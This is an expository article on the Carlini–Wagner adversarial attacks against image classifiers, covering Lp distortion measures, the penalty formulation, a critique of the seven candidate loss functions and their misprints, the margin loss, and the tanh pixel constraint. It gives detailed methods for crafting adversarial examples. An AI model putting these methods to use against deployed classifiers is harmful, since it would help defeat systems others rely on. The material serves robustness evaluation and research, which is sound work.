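# The Carlini–Wagner attack: how it is built and how it broke defenses against adversarial examples

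## Adversarial examples and the search for the smallest change

The Carlini–Wagner attacks are three algorithms that alter an image slightly so that a neural network gives it a wrong label chosen by the attacker. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, then both at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to measure how much an image must change before a network labels it differently. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they used the algorithms to break defensive distillation, which had stopped nearly every earlier attack.

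An input altered in this way is an adversarial example. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first described the effect in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Changes too faint for a person to notice made an image classifier label a series of ordinary photographs as ostriches. The problem remains unsolved. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli judge that networks are still far less robust than human vision. In *VanillaBench* (2026), Bunzel surveyed 98 models hardened against such attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The most robust model labels 93.6% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 75.28% when an attacker can change every color value by up to 8/255 of its range.

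### What a classifier computes

An image classifier is a function. Its input x is a list of n pixel intensities, each between 0 and 1, and its output is a list of m probabilities, one for each class. Just before the end the network holds a raw score for each class. These scores are the logits, Z(x). The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

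For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The label C(x) is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit.

Cross-entropy measures how badly such an output fits a given label. For label y it equals −log F(x)_y, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to that class. In the example it is 0.41 for the first class and 2.41 for the third. Training lowers the cross-entropy of the correct labels by adjusting the network's parameters. Most attacks use the same method but hold the parameters fixed and adjust the image.

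Nearly all the early experiments used three image collections. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits in gray, each 28 by 28 pixels, so n is 784. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 color images of common objects in ten classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. ImageNet is a far larger task, with 1,000 classes. Carlini and Wagner trained their own networks for the first two, reaching 99.5% accuracy on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10. For ImageNet they used an existing network, Inception v3, which takes color images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 numbers. Inception v3's five most likely answers include the correct class 96% of the time.

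### Four measures of a change

"Smallest change" means nothing until someone fixes a way to measure size. Write δ for the list of changes to the pixels, so that the altered image is x + δ. The usual measures are the Lp norms:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

The Lp norm is the sum of the absolute changes when p = 1 and the Euclidean length when p = 2. The L-infinity norm, the limit as p grows, is the largest single change. L0 counts the pixels that differ, and is not a true norm.

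Take an image of four gray pixels, (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4), and change it to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4). Then δ is (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0), and the four distortions are:

- L0 = 2, since two pixels differ
- L1 = 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7
- L2 = √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5
- L-infinity = 0.4

A second change, (0.2, 0.2, −0.2, 0.2), is smaller than the first by L2 distortion (0.4) and L-infinity distortion (0.2), but larger by L0 (4 pixels) and L1 (0.8). An attack that minimizes one norm can therefore make a larger change than necessary when measured by another, so anyone comparing attacks has to state which norm they are using.

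Distortion figures also depend on how each paper scales or counts the changes. Szegedy and colleagues divided the sum of squared changes by the number of pixels before taking the root, so their figure of 0.058 for one MNIST network corresponds to an L2 distortion of about 1.6. When measuring L0 on color images, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once however many of its three color values differ, whereas an earlier L0 attack counted each color value separately. Carlini and Wagner take no position on which norm best matches what people see. They chose L0, L2 and L-infinity because earlier attacks and defenses had used them.

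### The problem and its penalty form

A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, t. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, which is easier and sometimes less telling. On ImageNet, as Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, point out, it may do no more than turn one breed of sled dog into another. Carlini and Wagner treat only the targeted problem. With D for the chosen distance, it reads:

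$$\text{minimize } D(x, x+\delta) \quad \text{such that } C(x+\delta)=t, \quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n$$

Standard optimization methods can handle the second condition, which keeps every pixel within its legal range. The first condition is the obstacle, because C returns only a class label. A gradient method calculates how a quantity changes when each pixel changes slightly, then adjusts the pixels in the direction that helps. Across almost all of the input space, a tiny change to the image leaves the label unchanged, so the gradient is zero, and at the boundary between two classes the label jumps, so the gradient does not exist. If the network classifies an image as a cat, the label alone can't be used to work out which pixel changes would bring it closer to being classified as a dog.

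Marro and Lombardi (2023) proved in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which are built from sums, multiplications by constants and the function max(x, 0). No known algorithm efficiently solves every instance of an NP-complete problem. The result concerns the worst case, so individual images may be easy, but it explains why practical attacks compute approximate answers.

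Szegedy and colleagues got around the label condition by swapping it for a quantity that does have a slope. In Carlini and Wagner's notation, which squares the L2 distance, their version is:

$$\text{minimize } c\cdot\|\delta\|_2^2 + \text{loss}_t(x+\delta) \quad \text{such that } x+\delta\in[0,1]^n$$

The loss is typically the cross-entropy for the target label. It falls as the target's probability rises, long before the label changes, so the optimizer can follow it toward the target. The constant c sets the weight on distance. If c is too high, the best solution stays close to the original image and keeps its label, and if c is too low, the attack reaches the target but distorts the image more than necessary. Szegedy and colleagues therefore solved the problem repeatedly with different values of c, looking for the closest image that the network labeled t.

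Carlini and Wagner kept the idea and moved the constant to the other term:

$$\text{minimize } D(x,x+\delta) + c\cdot f(x+\delta) \quad \text{such that } x+\delta\in[0,1]^n$$

The function f must be zero or negative exactly when the network gives the label t. Carlini and Wagner eventually chose the margin loss, which compares logits directly. Because the 2016 form moves the constant c from the distance term to f, raising c has the opposite effect in the two forms. It pulls the image back toward the original in the 2013 form and pushes it toward the target class in the 2016 form.

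Carlini and Wagner call the penalty form equivalent to the constrained problem, in the sense that some value of c gives both the same best solution. Szegedy and colleagues were more cautious. Their method would be exact if the loss were convex, that is, shaped like a single bowl, but a neural network's loss is not. Even with a good c, an optimizer can settle in a dip that is not the lowest one.

### The attacks available in 2016

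The method of Szegedy and colleagues is named after its optimizer, L-BFGS, which estimates a function's curvature from successive gradients and can keep each variable within set limits. The method was slow, but it found close adversarial examples for every image and network they tried.

The fast gradient sign method gives up precision for speed. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started from a linear model with weights w. If no pixel may move by more than ε, the most damaging change moves every pixel by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The score then shifts by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n the number of pixels. The limit per pixel stays fixed while the effect grows with the size of the image. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work, with the gradient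 of the cross-entropy J in place of the weights:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\cdot\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,y))$$

For an untargeted attack, y is the correct label. A targeted attack instead subtracts the gradient for the target label. Either attack needs only one gradient computation. With ε = 0.25, a quarter of the pixel range, the method gave one MNIST network an error rate of 89.4%. It does not search for the smallest ε that works.

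Kurakin and colleagues replaced the single step with many small ones. Starting from the original image, each step moves every pixel by a small amount α in the direction of the gradient's sign, then clips the result to keep each pixel within ε of its original value and inside the legal range. They ran both methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The one-step method halved Inception v3's accuracy even at the smallest ε. At moderate ε, the iterative method reduced accuracy further with finer changes, because it recomputes the gradient at each step.

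The leading L0 attack was the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). At each step, JSMA computes how every pixel affects every class and scores pixels in pairs. A pair qualifies if raising both pixels would increase the target class's score and lower the combined score of all the other classes. JSMA picks the pair with the largest product of those two effects, sets both pixels to full intensity, and repeats until the network chooses the target class or the attack reaches its limit on changed pixels. It uses pairs because very few single pixels meet both conditions. On MNIST it succeeded in 97.10% of attempts, changing 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 out of 784.

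Papernot and colleagues originally took JSMA's derivatives from the logits because they found that the softmax produces extreme derivatives, which make the saliency map less accurate. But when they tested the attack against defensive distillation, they used the softmax outputs. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this with them, and call the logit version JSMA-Z and the softmax version JSMA-F.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced an untargeted attack that looks for a small L2 change. In a linear classifier, flat boundaries separate the classes, and the shortest way to change an image's label is to move it perpendicular to the nearest boundary. DeepFool approximates the network by a linear classifier around the current image, steps to the nearest approximate boundary, and repeats until the label changes. It lengthens the final change by 2% to move the image across the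 boundary. On one MNIST network, the average change was 0.20 times the length of the image, compared with 0.25 for L-BFGS and 1.0 for fast gradient sign. DeepFool took 110 milliseconds per image, while L-BFGS took over four seconds. The comparison puts fast gradient sign at a disadvantage, because that method is designed for L-infinity and had to use a single ε for the whole test set. DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest change.

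### What a successful attack proves

All of these attacks need gradients, so they assume an attacker who knows the network's architecture and parameters. Carlini and Wagner adopt this white-box assumption. They consider it realistic because an attacker without such access can train a substitute network by querying the real one, attack the substitute, and rely on the resulting examples to fool the real one too.

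Some target labels are much harder to reach than others, so Carlini and Wagner report three cases. In the average case, they pick the target at random from the incorrect labels. In the best case for the attacker, they attack every incorrect label and keep the easiest one, and in the worst case they keep the hardest. The best case is in effect a thorough untargeted attack, and it requires no change to images that the network already gets wrong, which for their CIFAR-10 network is one in five. On ImageNet, running all 999 incorrect labels would take too long, so they sampled 100.

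If an attack finds an adversarial example at distance 1.5, the smallest possible change is at most 1.5, and a better attack may find an example at 1.1. A successful attack therefore gives only an upper bound on the network's robustness. When an attack fails, or finds only distant examples, the network may be robust or the search may have been poor. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, note that a high robustness score under AutoAttack, today's standard set of attacks, doesn't show which explanation is right. Salvatore and colleagues likewise describe every measured value of robust accuracy, the share of images that survive attack, as an upper bound. Stronger attacks may exist, so the best CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy of 75.28% could still fall.

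A lower bound requires a proof that no adversarial example lies within some distance. Such proofs are feasible for very small networks, and they show how loose the upper bounds from attacks are. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) took an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons and started from adversarial examples found by the Carlini–Wagner attack. They then used a verification program, Reluplex, to search for closer examples until it could prove that none remained, to within 0.001. Under the L-infinity distance, it finished 38 of 90 cases. In those cases, the attack's average distance was 0.042, the average true minimum was 0.038, and the average improvement was 11.6%. In many instances, though, the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's distance, because gradient descent had started in the wrong direction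 and ended in a local minimum. The 38 finished cases started from closer examples, on average, than the full set of 90, so they may not be typical.

Other measurements also show that the attack often misses the smallest change. In *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (2022), a solver reduced the Carlini–Wagner distances in 85.2% of instances, by a median of 6% and at most 14%. Combining attacks gives a closer estimate. Marro and Lombardi ran seven together on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and overestimated the true distance by 2.04% to 4.65% on average. These results don't establish how large the error is for a network the size of Inception v3. In 2017, Carlini and colleagues wrote that sound verification was limited to networks of a few hundred nodes.

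## Choosing the loss function: seven candidates compared

The penalty form needs a function f that is zero or negative exactly when the network gives the label t. Many functions come close to meeting that condition, and there was no theoretical reason to prefer one. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner therefore tested seven in the same attack and built their final attacks on the one that found the closest adversarial examples.

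### The seven candidates

Write (e)⁺ for max(e, 0), and softplus(e) for log(1 + exp(e)), a smooth curve that stays near zero when e is very negative and near e when e is large. As printed, the candidates are:

$$\begin{aligned}
f_1(x') &= -\text{loss}_{F,t}(x') + 1\\
f_2(x') &= \big(\max_{i\neq t} F(x')_i - F(x')_t\big)^+\\
f_3(x') &= \text{softplus}\big(\max_{i\neq t} F(x')_i - F(x')_t\big) - \log 2\\
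f_4(x') &= \big(0.5 - F(x')_t\big)^+\\
f_5(x') &= -\log\big(2F(x')_t - 2\big)\\
f_6(x') &= \big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t\big)^+\\
f_7(x') &= \text{softplus}\big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t\big) - \log 2
\end{aligned}$$

Here loss is the cross-entropy for the target label. The functions f1 to f5 use the softmax probabilities, while f6 and f7 use the logits. Otherwise, f2 and f6 are the same function. Both measure how far the highest-scoring other class is ahead of the target, and both are zero when the target is ahead. f3 and f7 replace the cut-off at zero in f2 and f6 with softplus, which is smooth. Since softplus(0) is log 2, they subtract log 2 to make the value zero when the two classes tie.

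The function f4 measures how far the target class's probability falls below 0.5. This is stricter than requiring the target to be the most likely class. If the target has probability 0.40 and two other classes have 0.35 and 0.25, the network already classifies the input as the target, but f4 is still 0.1 and the attack keeps trying to raise the target's probability.

### Two misprints

The printed formulas for f1 and f5 can't be right. The cross-entropy for the target is −log F_t, where F_t is the target's probability, so f1 equals 1 + log F_t, and minimizing it would drive F_t toward zero. In f5, the logarithm is taken of 2F_t − 2, which is never positive because F_t never exceeds 1, so the logarithm has no real value.

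The two misprints look like leftovers from rewriting the list for targeted attacks. In an earlier version of the paper, Carlini and Wagner compared the functions for untargeted attacks, and the formulas referred to the correct class s. In that version, f1 was 1 − loss for class s, and f5 was −log(2 − 2F_s). Both make sense, because minimizing either one lowers the probability of the correct class.

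In *Reflecting on “Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks”*, Carlini (2022) admits that two of the equations are wrong, without saying which. He calls the errors trivial, says that rescaling by a constant fixes them, and says he left them in because he regards a paper as a record of its time. Flipping the sign does fix f1, but f5 requires removing the constant term inside the logarithm. This leaves −log(2F_t), which is zero when the target class has probability 0.5.

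The corrected f1, −log F_t − 1, and the corrected f5, −log F_t − log 2, differ only by a constant. They therefore have the same gradient everywhere and should lead an optimizer to the same images, but Carlini and Wagner report clearly different results for them. Either at least one of the functions they ran differed from the obvious correction, or something else differed between the two runs. The released code doesn't show which, because the attack in Carlini's *l2_attack.py* (2016) contains only the logit loss that performed best.

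### The test

For each candidate, Carlini and Wagner attacked 1,000 random instances. They searched for the trade-off constant c in 20 steps, and at each step ran 10,000 iterations of Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes. They did this on MNIST and CIFAR-10, found the same ranking on both, and published only the MNIST figures. The table below gives the mean L2 distortion and, in brackets, the success rate when a tanh function keeps the pixels in range. (The original table also covers two other ways of doing that.)

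| Loss | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1, cross-entropy | 2.46 (100%) | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
| f2, probability lead | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| f3, smoothed f2 | 4.54 (77%) | 3.47 (44%) | 3.09 (17%) |
| f4, shortfall from one half | 5.01 (86%) | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
| f5, logarithm of probability | 1.97 (100%) | 3.58 (100%) | 6.42 (100%) |
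| f6, logit lead | 1.94 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
| f7, smoothed f6 | 1.96 (100%) | 3.53 (100%) | 6.20 (100%) |

The means cover only successful attacks, so some are misleading. In the average case, f2 has a lower mean than f6, 3.22 against 3.47, but it failed on 56% of attempts. As the targets get harder, the mean for f6 triples while the mean for f2 falls, probably because f2 reached only the easiest 18% of the worst-case targets and its mean leaves out the distances the rest would have required. A fair comparison starts with the success rates, which are clearly lowest for f2, f3 and f4.

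Carlini and Wagner nevertheless call cross-entropy (f1) the worst performer, which is true only among the four losses that always succeeded. In the average case, f1's distortion is 25% higher than f6's, whereas f4 missed nearly half of its targets. The order of f5, f6 and f7 is also less certain than the table suggests. Their average-case distortions are within about 3% of each other, and the published table omits the standard deviations mentioned in its caption. In the earlier, untargeted comparison, f5 and f6 tied at 1.11, with standard deviations of about 0.4.

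The table's unit is also doubtful, as it probably lists squared distances, the quantity that the L2 attack minimizes. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) reran the finished attack on an MNIST network of the same design. They measured mean L2 distances of 1.95 in the average case and 2.54 in the worst case, close to the square roots of 3.47 and 6.03 (1.86 and 2.46). If the table's distances are squared, cross-entropy's examples lay only about 12% farther from the originals than f6's did.

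### Why a loss on probabilities stalls

Take a network with two classes, the original class s and the target t, and let g be the original's lead in logits, Z_s − Z_t. The target's probability is then

$$F_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{g}}, \qquad \left|\frac{dF_t}{dg}\right| = F_t(1-F_t)$$

When the lead is 14, F_t and its slope are both about 8 × 10⁻⁷, so reducing the lead slightly has almost no effect on the probability. At the boundary, where g = 0, the slope is 0.25, about 300,000 times as steep.

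Suppose the lead shrinks by 7 for every unit of distance the image moves, so that the boundary lies at distance 2. The attack minimizes distance plus c times the loss. Moving away from the original lowers that sum only where c times the slope of the loss is greater than 1. With f4, the slope per unit of distance is 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ at the start, so the image doesn't move unless c exceeds about 170,000. Near the boundary the slope is 1.75, so a c of 0.6 would be enough. With f6 the slope is 7 the whole way, so any c above 0.143 takes the image to the boundary. There f6 becomes zero, and the distance term stops the image from going farther.

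No single c suits f4 at both the start and the end of the optimization. If c is too small, the image doesn't move and the attack fails. If c is large enough to move it, the loss soon outweighs the distance by a factor of hundreds of thousands, and the optimizer takes whichever direction lowers the loss fastest, however much distortion that adds. Squaring the distance, as the L2 attack does, doesn't solve the problem. The squared distance has zero slope at the original image, so any positive c moves the image slightly, but with f4 and c = 1 it would stop about three millionths of a unit away.

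Carlini and Wagner checked this account on real networks. When they tried values of c from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, f4 needed an average of 10⁶. They also report an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰, or about 10⁻⁶, around the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. By the time the image reaches that example, c is roughly a million times larger than necessary. They apply the argument to f1 and f4 by name, but it fits f2 and f3 just as well. With two classes, f2 equals 1 − 2F_t until the target becomes the more likely class, so its slope is twice that of f4 and vanishes in the same way.

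The two-class example assumes that the logits change steadily as the image changes. To test this, Carlini and Wagner made adversarial examples from the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10. They interpolated linearly between each original and its adversarial version and recorded the target class's logit along the way. The logit was mostly linear, with a correlation coefficient above 0.9, so the probability followed an S-shaped curve.

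A correlation of that size is weak evidence for a constant slope. The curve y = x² between 0 and 1 has a correlation of 0.97 with a straight line, even though its slope starts at zero. The optimizer also may not follow the straight line between two images. The success rates are better evidence. The functions f2 and f6 differ only in that f2 uses probabilities and f6 uses logits, and in the average case f2 succeeded 44% of the time and f6 always succeeded.

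Carlini and Wagner (2017) applied this lesson to later attacks in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. They put the best c at roughly one divided by the size of the loss's gradient. During an attack, a loss on logits usually varies by only one order of magnitude, while a loss on probabilities varies by several, so only the logit loss has a usable c. When they needed new losses to get past particular detectors, they often chose ones whose magnitude is similarly steady.

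### Cross-entropy needs another explanation

The argument does not carry over to f1 in a targeted attack, although Carlini and Wagner say a similar one applies, because f1 uses the logarithm of F_t. In the two-class example, the slope of −log F_t with respect to the lead is 1 − F_t, which falls from 0.999999 at a lead of 14 to 0.5 at the boundary. Over the same range, the slope of F_t itself grows 300,000-fold. One constant can handle a slope that only halves, and f1 did reach its target every time.

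Cross-entropy is really a close relative of f6. Written in logits, it is

$$-\log F_t = \log\sum_i e^{Z_i} - Z_t$$

The logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits is a smoothed maximum. It lies between the largest logit and the largest logit plus log m, where m is the number of classes. Cross-entropy for the target is this logarithm minus the target's logit, so it always lies between f6 and f6 + log m. For ten classes, log m is about 2.3, so when the target's logit is 14 below the largest, the two losses are nearly the same.

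The vanishing slope does affect cross-entropy in an untargeted attack, where the attacker minimizes log F_s, the logarithm of the correct class's probability. In the two-class example, its slope is 1 − F_s, which equals F_t and starts at 8 × 10⁻⁷. Carlini and Wagner write that the gradient of f1 is identical to F_t. With two classes, that is true of the untargeted formula in their earlier version but false of the targeted one that replaced it, so the explanation may also be left over from the earlier version.

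Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, tested untargeted attacks on two small CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, one of them trained with weight decay, which penalizes large weights. With the logit loss, the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on every image, at average distortions of 0.214 for the network with weight decay and 0.188 for the one without. When they replaced the logit loss with one minus the cross-entropy of the true label, success fell to 93.41% with weight decay and 88.62% without it. On the images where the attack failed, the cross-entropy was zero, so its gradient gave the optimizer no useful direction. The lower success rate without weight decay fits this explanation, since large weights inflate the gaps between logits. Carlini and Wagner had no such failures in their earlier untargeted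 test, but the mean distortion was 2.03 with cross-entropy, compared with 1.11 with f6.

That earlier version also gave a different reason for cross-entropy's poor performance. The untargeted loss has no lower limit, so once the network mislabels the image, the optimizer can keep lowering the loss by moving farther away. It ends up with examples that are strongly misclassified but far from the original. This reason doesn't apply to the targeted attack either, because −log F_t can't fall below zero. At a two-class boundary it is 0.69, so moving past the boundary can lower it by at most that much.

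Something else must account for the larger distortion of the targeted f1. A milder form of overshooting is one possible explanation, but two things count against it. Past the boundary f6 is flat, while cross-entropy still has a slope, so the distance the image moves under cross-entropy depends on the exact value of c. In the example with the boundary at distance 2, and with squared distance, cross-entropy leaves the image at the boundary when c is 1.14. A c ten times larger moves it to 2.39, which is 20% farther. With f6, every c above 0.57 gives exactly 2. However, 20 search steps should find c much more accurately than to within a factor of ten. Also, f7, which with two classes equals cross-entropy minus log 2, has the same slope past the boundary, yet its average-case distortion was only 2% above f6's.

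Another possible explanation is how cross-entropy treats the remaining classes. Its gradient pushes down every other class in proportion to that class's probability, while f6 pushes down only the strongest. When several classes are close together, cross-entropy may use distortion to push down classes that aren't preventing the target from ranking first. *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) prefers the Carlini–Wagner loss to cross-entropy for a similar reason. In its experiments, attackers control some of the models whose outputs a system combines, and the Carlini–Wagner loss made their attacks stronger because it concentrates on the two most likely classes. This could explain part of f1's deficit against f6. It can't explain the deficit against f5, which in its corrected form treats the other classes exactly as f1 does. That difference must come from the implementation or from some part of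 the test that the published formulas leave out.

There is good evidence that cross-entropy can do nearly as well when the attack uses it differently. The attack by Rony and colleagues has no constant c. At each step it moves the image a set length in the direction of the cross-entropy gradient. It then rescales the total change to a chosen length, which shrinks by 5% if the image is already adversarial and grows by 5% if it isn't. With 1,000 steps per image, the average targeted distortion on MNIST was 1.951, against 1.948 for the Carlini–Wagner attack. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.287 against 0.280.

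This result is expected with two classes, because all seven losses, once corrected, depend only on the lead g. Wherever their gradients are nonzero, the gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length, so an attack that discards the length takes the same step with any of the losses. The choice of loss matters so much in the Carlini–Wagner attack because that attack adds the loss to a distance and has to balance the two.

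The ranking also does not hold for every attack and dataset. *LP-BFGS attack* (2022) compared cross-entropy with the Carlini–Wagner loss and a logarithmic version of that loss, in an attack that may change only a limited number of pixels. Cross-entropy was the weakest on CIFAR-10 and the strongest on ImageNet. The Carlini–Wagner losses tended to produce less visible changes.

### The margin loss

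The winning f6 follows almost directly from the definition of a label. The network chooses t when Z_t is at least as large as every other logit, so the condition C(x') = t amounts to

$$\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t \leq 0$$

(ties aside). The left side is already a usable loss, but on its own it has no floor. An optimizer could keep lowering it by making the target ever more dominant, at the cost of more distortion. Cutting it off at zero removes that incentive and gives f6. For the finished attack, Carlini and Wagner replaced the zero with −κ, where the confidence parameter κ sets how large a lead the target must gain:

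$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

This is the margin loss. According to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), its advantage over cross-entropy is its floor, which keeps the loss constant once the image has the target label, so that the attack then only reduces the distance.

For an untargeted attack, the correct label y takes the place of the target and the signs change:

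$$f(x') = \max\Big(Z(x')_y - \max_{i\neq y} Z(x')_i,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

Minimizing this loss lowers the correct class's score relative to that of the highest-scoring other class. The attacker doesn't have to specify that other class, and it can change during the search.

The gradient of the targeted loss is simple. Let j be the strongest class other than t. Then

$$\nabla f(x') = \begin{cases}\nabla Z(x')_j - \nabla Z(x')_t & \text{if } Z(x')_j - Z(x')_t > -\kappa\\ 0 & \text{if } Z(x')_j - Z(x')_t < -\kappa\end{cases}$$

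This loss doesn't use softmax, so its gradient doesn't shrink when the network is very confident. But the loss has a kink wherever another class overtakes j, because the gradient switches abruptly to that class.

If a classifier gives three classes the logits (5, 2, −1), where the first class is correct and the third is the target, the margin loss with κ = 0 is 5 − (−1) = 6. Its gradient with respect to the logits is (1, 0, −1), so a descent step lowers the first logit, raises the third and leaves the second unchanged. The softmax probabilities are about 0.950, 0.047 and 0.002. The cross-entropy for the target is 6.05, with gradient (0.950, 0.047, −0.998), which at this stage is nearly the same as the margin loss's gradient. The gradient of the target's probability has no entry larger than 0.0024 in magnitude. An untargeted attack on the same image would start with a margin loss of 5 − 2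 = 3, because the second class is easier to reach.

Suppose the attack then brings the logits to (3, 3.5, 4). The target class now has the highest logit, so the margin loss and its gradient are both zero. The optimizer only moves the image back toward the original until the second class's logit exceeds the target's and the loss becomes positive again. Cross-entropy at the same point is 0.68 with gradient (0.186, 0.307, −0.494), so it still pushes the image to raise the target's probability.

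The released program uses a slightly different formula, max(0, Z_j − Z_t + κ), which is the margin loss plus κ and has the same gradient. The instructions in the code's repository, Carlini's *nn robust attacks* (2016), tell users to supply a network without its softmax layer. A user who forgets would unknowingly run f2 instead of f6 and might mistake the attack's failures for robustness. To prevent this, Carlini's *l0_attack.py* (2016) stops with an error if a network's outputs all lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

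## Solving the L2 problem: pixel limits, the trade-off constant and the optimizer

The margin loss takes care of the label. To turn it into a working attack, Carlini and Wagner still had to keep every pixel between 0 and 1, find a value for the constant c, and run an optimizer for long enough. Their L2 attack minimizes

$$\Big\|\tfrac12(\tanh w+1)-x\Big\|_2^2 + c\cdot f\Big(\tfrac12(\tanh w+1)\Big)$$

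over a new variable w, which holds one unrestricted number for each pixel value. The distance is squared, so its gradient with respect to the new image x' is simply 2(x' − x). The plain L2 distance has no gradient at the original image, which is where the search starts.

### Three ways to keep pixels in range

Unlike L-BFGS, Adam and ordinary gradient descent have no built-in way to enforce limits on their variables, so Carlini and Wagner compared three ways to impose these limits.

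Projected gradient descent takes a normal step and then clips every pixel to the allowed range. This works well with plain gradient descent but can work poorly with optimizers that use momentum. Suppose a pixel is at 0.98 and the running average of past gradients moves it up by 0.05, to 1.03. Clipping sets the pixel to 1 but doesn't change the running average, so the next step may push the pixel up again even if the newest gradient would move it down.

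Clipped gradient descent clips only the copy of the pixel that goes into f, so the stored value can drift to, say, 1.3 while the network receives 1. Lowering the stored value to 1.2 doesn't change the network's input, so f has zero slope there and can't direct the optimizer to a better value such as 0.9. Carlini and Wagner describe such a pixel as stuck. In their formula, though, the distance term still uses the unclipped value, so it would keep pulling the pixel back toward its original intensity, regardless of how that affects the classifier's output.

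The third method is the change of variables in the formula above:

$$x' = \tfrac12(\tanh w + 1)$$

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1 for every real number, x' is always a legal pixel value, and any optimizer can work on w without restrictions. With the logit loss f6, all three methods succeeded on every MNIST instance, at these mean distortions:

| Method | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
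| Change of variables | 1.94 | 3.47 | 6.03 |
| Projected descent | 1.95 | 3.41 | 5.89 |
| Clipped descent | 2.18 | 4.11 | 7.50 |

Projected descent did about as well as tanh, and in the average case it did slightly better with all four losses that always succeed. Clipping was clearly worse, though if the figures are squared distances, as seems likely, its examples in the average case were only about 9% farther from the original images than those from tanh. So the attack uses the tanh trick, probably its best-known detail, more for convenience than because of these results.

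Later attacks often enforce the pixel limits without Carlini and Wagner's change of variables. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, project the image onto the legal range after each step. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack*, hold pixels that hit a limit there and move the remaining pixels farther, so that the step still covers the intended share of the way to the estimated boundary.

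### What tanh does to the gradient

By the chain rule, the gradient for w is the gradient for x' multiplied by dx'/dw. The derivative of tanh w is 1 − tanh² w, and tanh w equals 2x' − 1, so

$$\frac{dx'}{dw} = \tfrac12\big(1-(2x'-1)^2\big) = 2x'(1-x')$$

The factor is 0.5 for a mid-gray pixel (x' = 0.5) and 0.0198, about 25 times smaller, for a nearly black one (x' = 0.01). In plain gradient descent, this factor scales the change twice, once when the step in w is computed and again when w is converted back to a pixel value, so given equal gradients, the gray pixel moves about 640 times as far as the dark one. Adam divides each step by the typical size of that variable's recent gradients, which cancels the first factor and leaves a ratio of about 25.

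Pixels of exactly 0 or 1 are harder to handle. To start from the original image, the program has to compute w = arctanh(2x − 1), which is infinite at those values. MNIST images have a pure black background, so nearly every digit would produce infinite values. Carlini's program stores pixels on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5 and multiplies them by 1.999999 instead of 2 before taking the arctanh. Black becomes −0.9999995, so w starts at about −7.6. The program also measures distance from this slightly compressed copy, which differs from the original by at most 0.00000025 per pixel.

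Such a pixel can move, but very slowly at first, because its factor dx'/dw starts at 5 × 10⁻⁷. With Carlini's learning rate of 0.01, Adam changes w by roughly 0.01 per iteration, so a black pixel needs about 530 iterations to reach an intensity of 0.01 and about 760 to reach 0.5. After 100 iterations, its intensity would still be about two millionths. An attack of only 100 iterations therefore needs a much higher learning rate, at least on MNIST. When Rony and colleagues tested such short runs in 2018, they first searched over rates from 0.01 to 1.

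### Finding c by binary search

The role of c is easiest to see with a single number δ in place of an image, ignoring pixel limits. Say the target class starts 4 logits behind and gains 2 for each unit of δ. The attack then minimizes

$$\delta^2 + c\cdot\max(4-2\delta,\,0)$$

The label changes at δ = 2. Below that point, the slope of the whole expression is 2δ − 2c, which is zero at δ = c. If c is less than 2, the minimum is at δ = c, before the label changes, so the attack fails. If c is 2 or more, the expression falls until δ = 2 and then rises, because the loss is zero beyond that point and only the distance remains. All these values of c therefore give the same answer, δ = 2.

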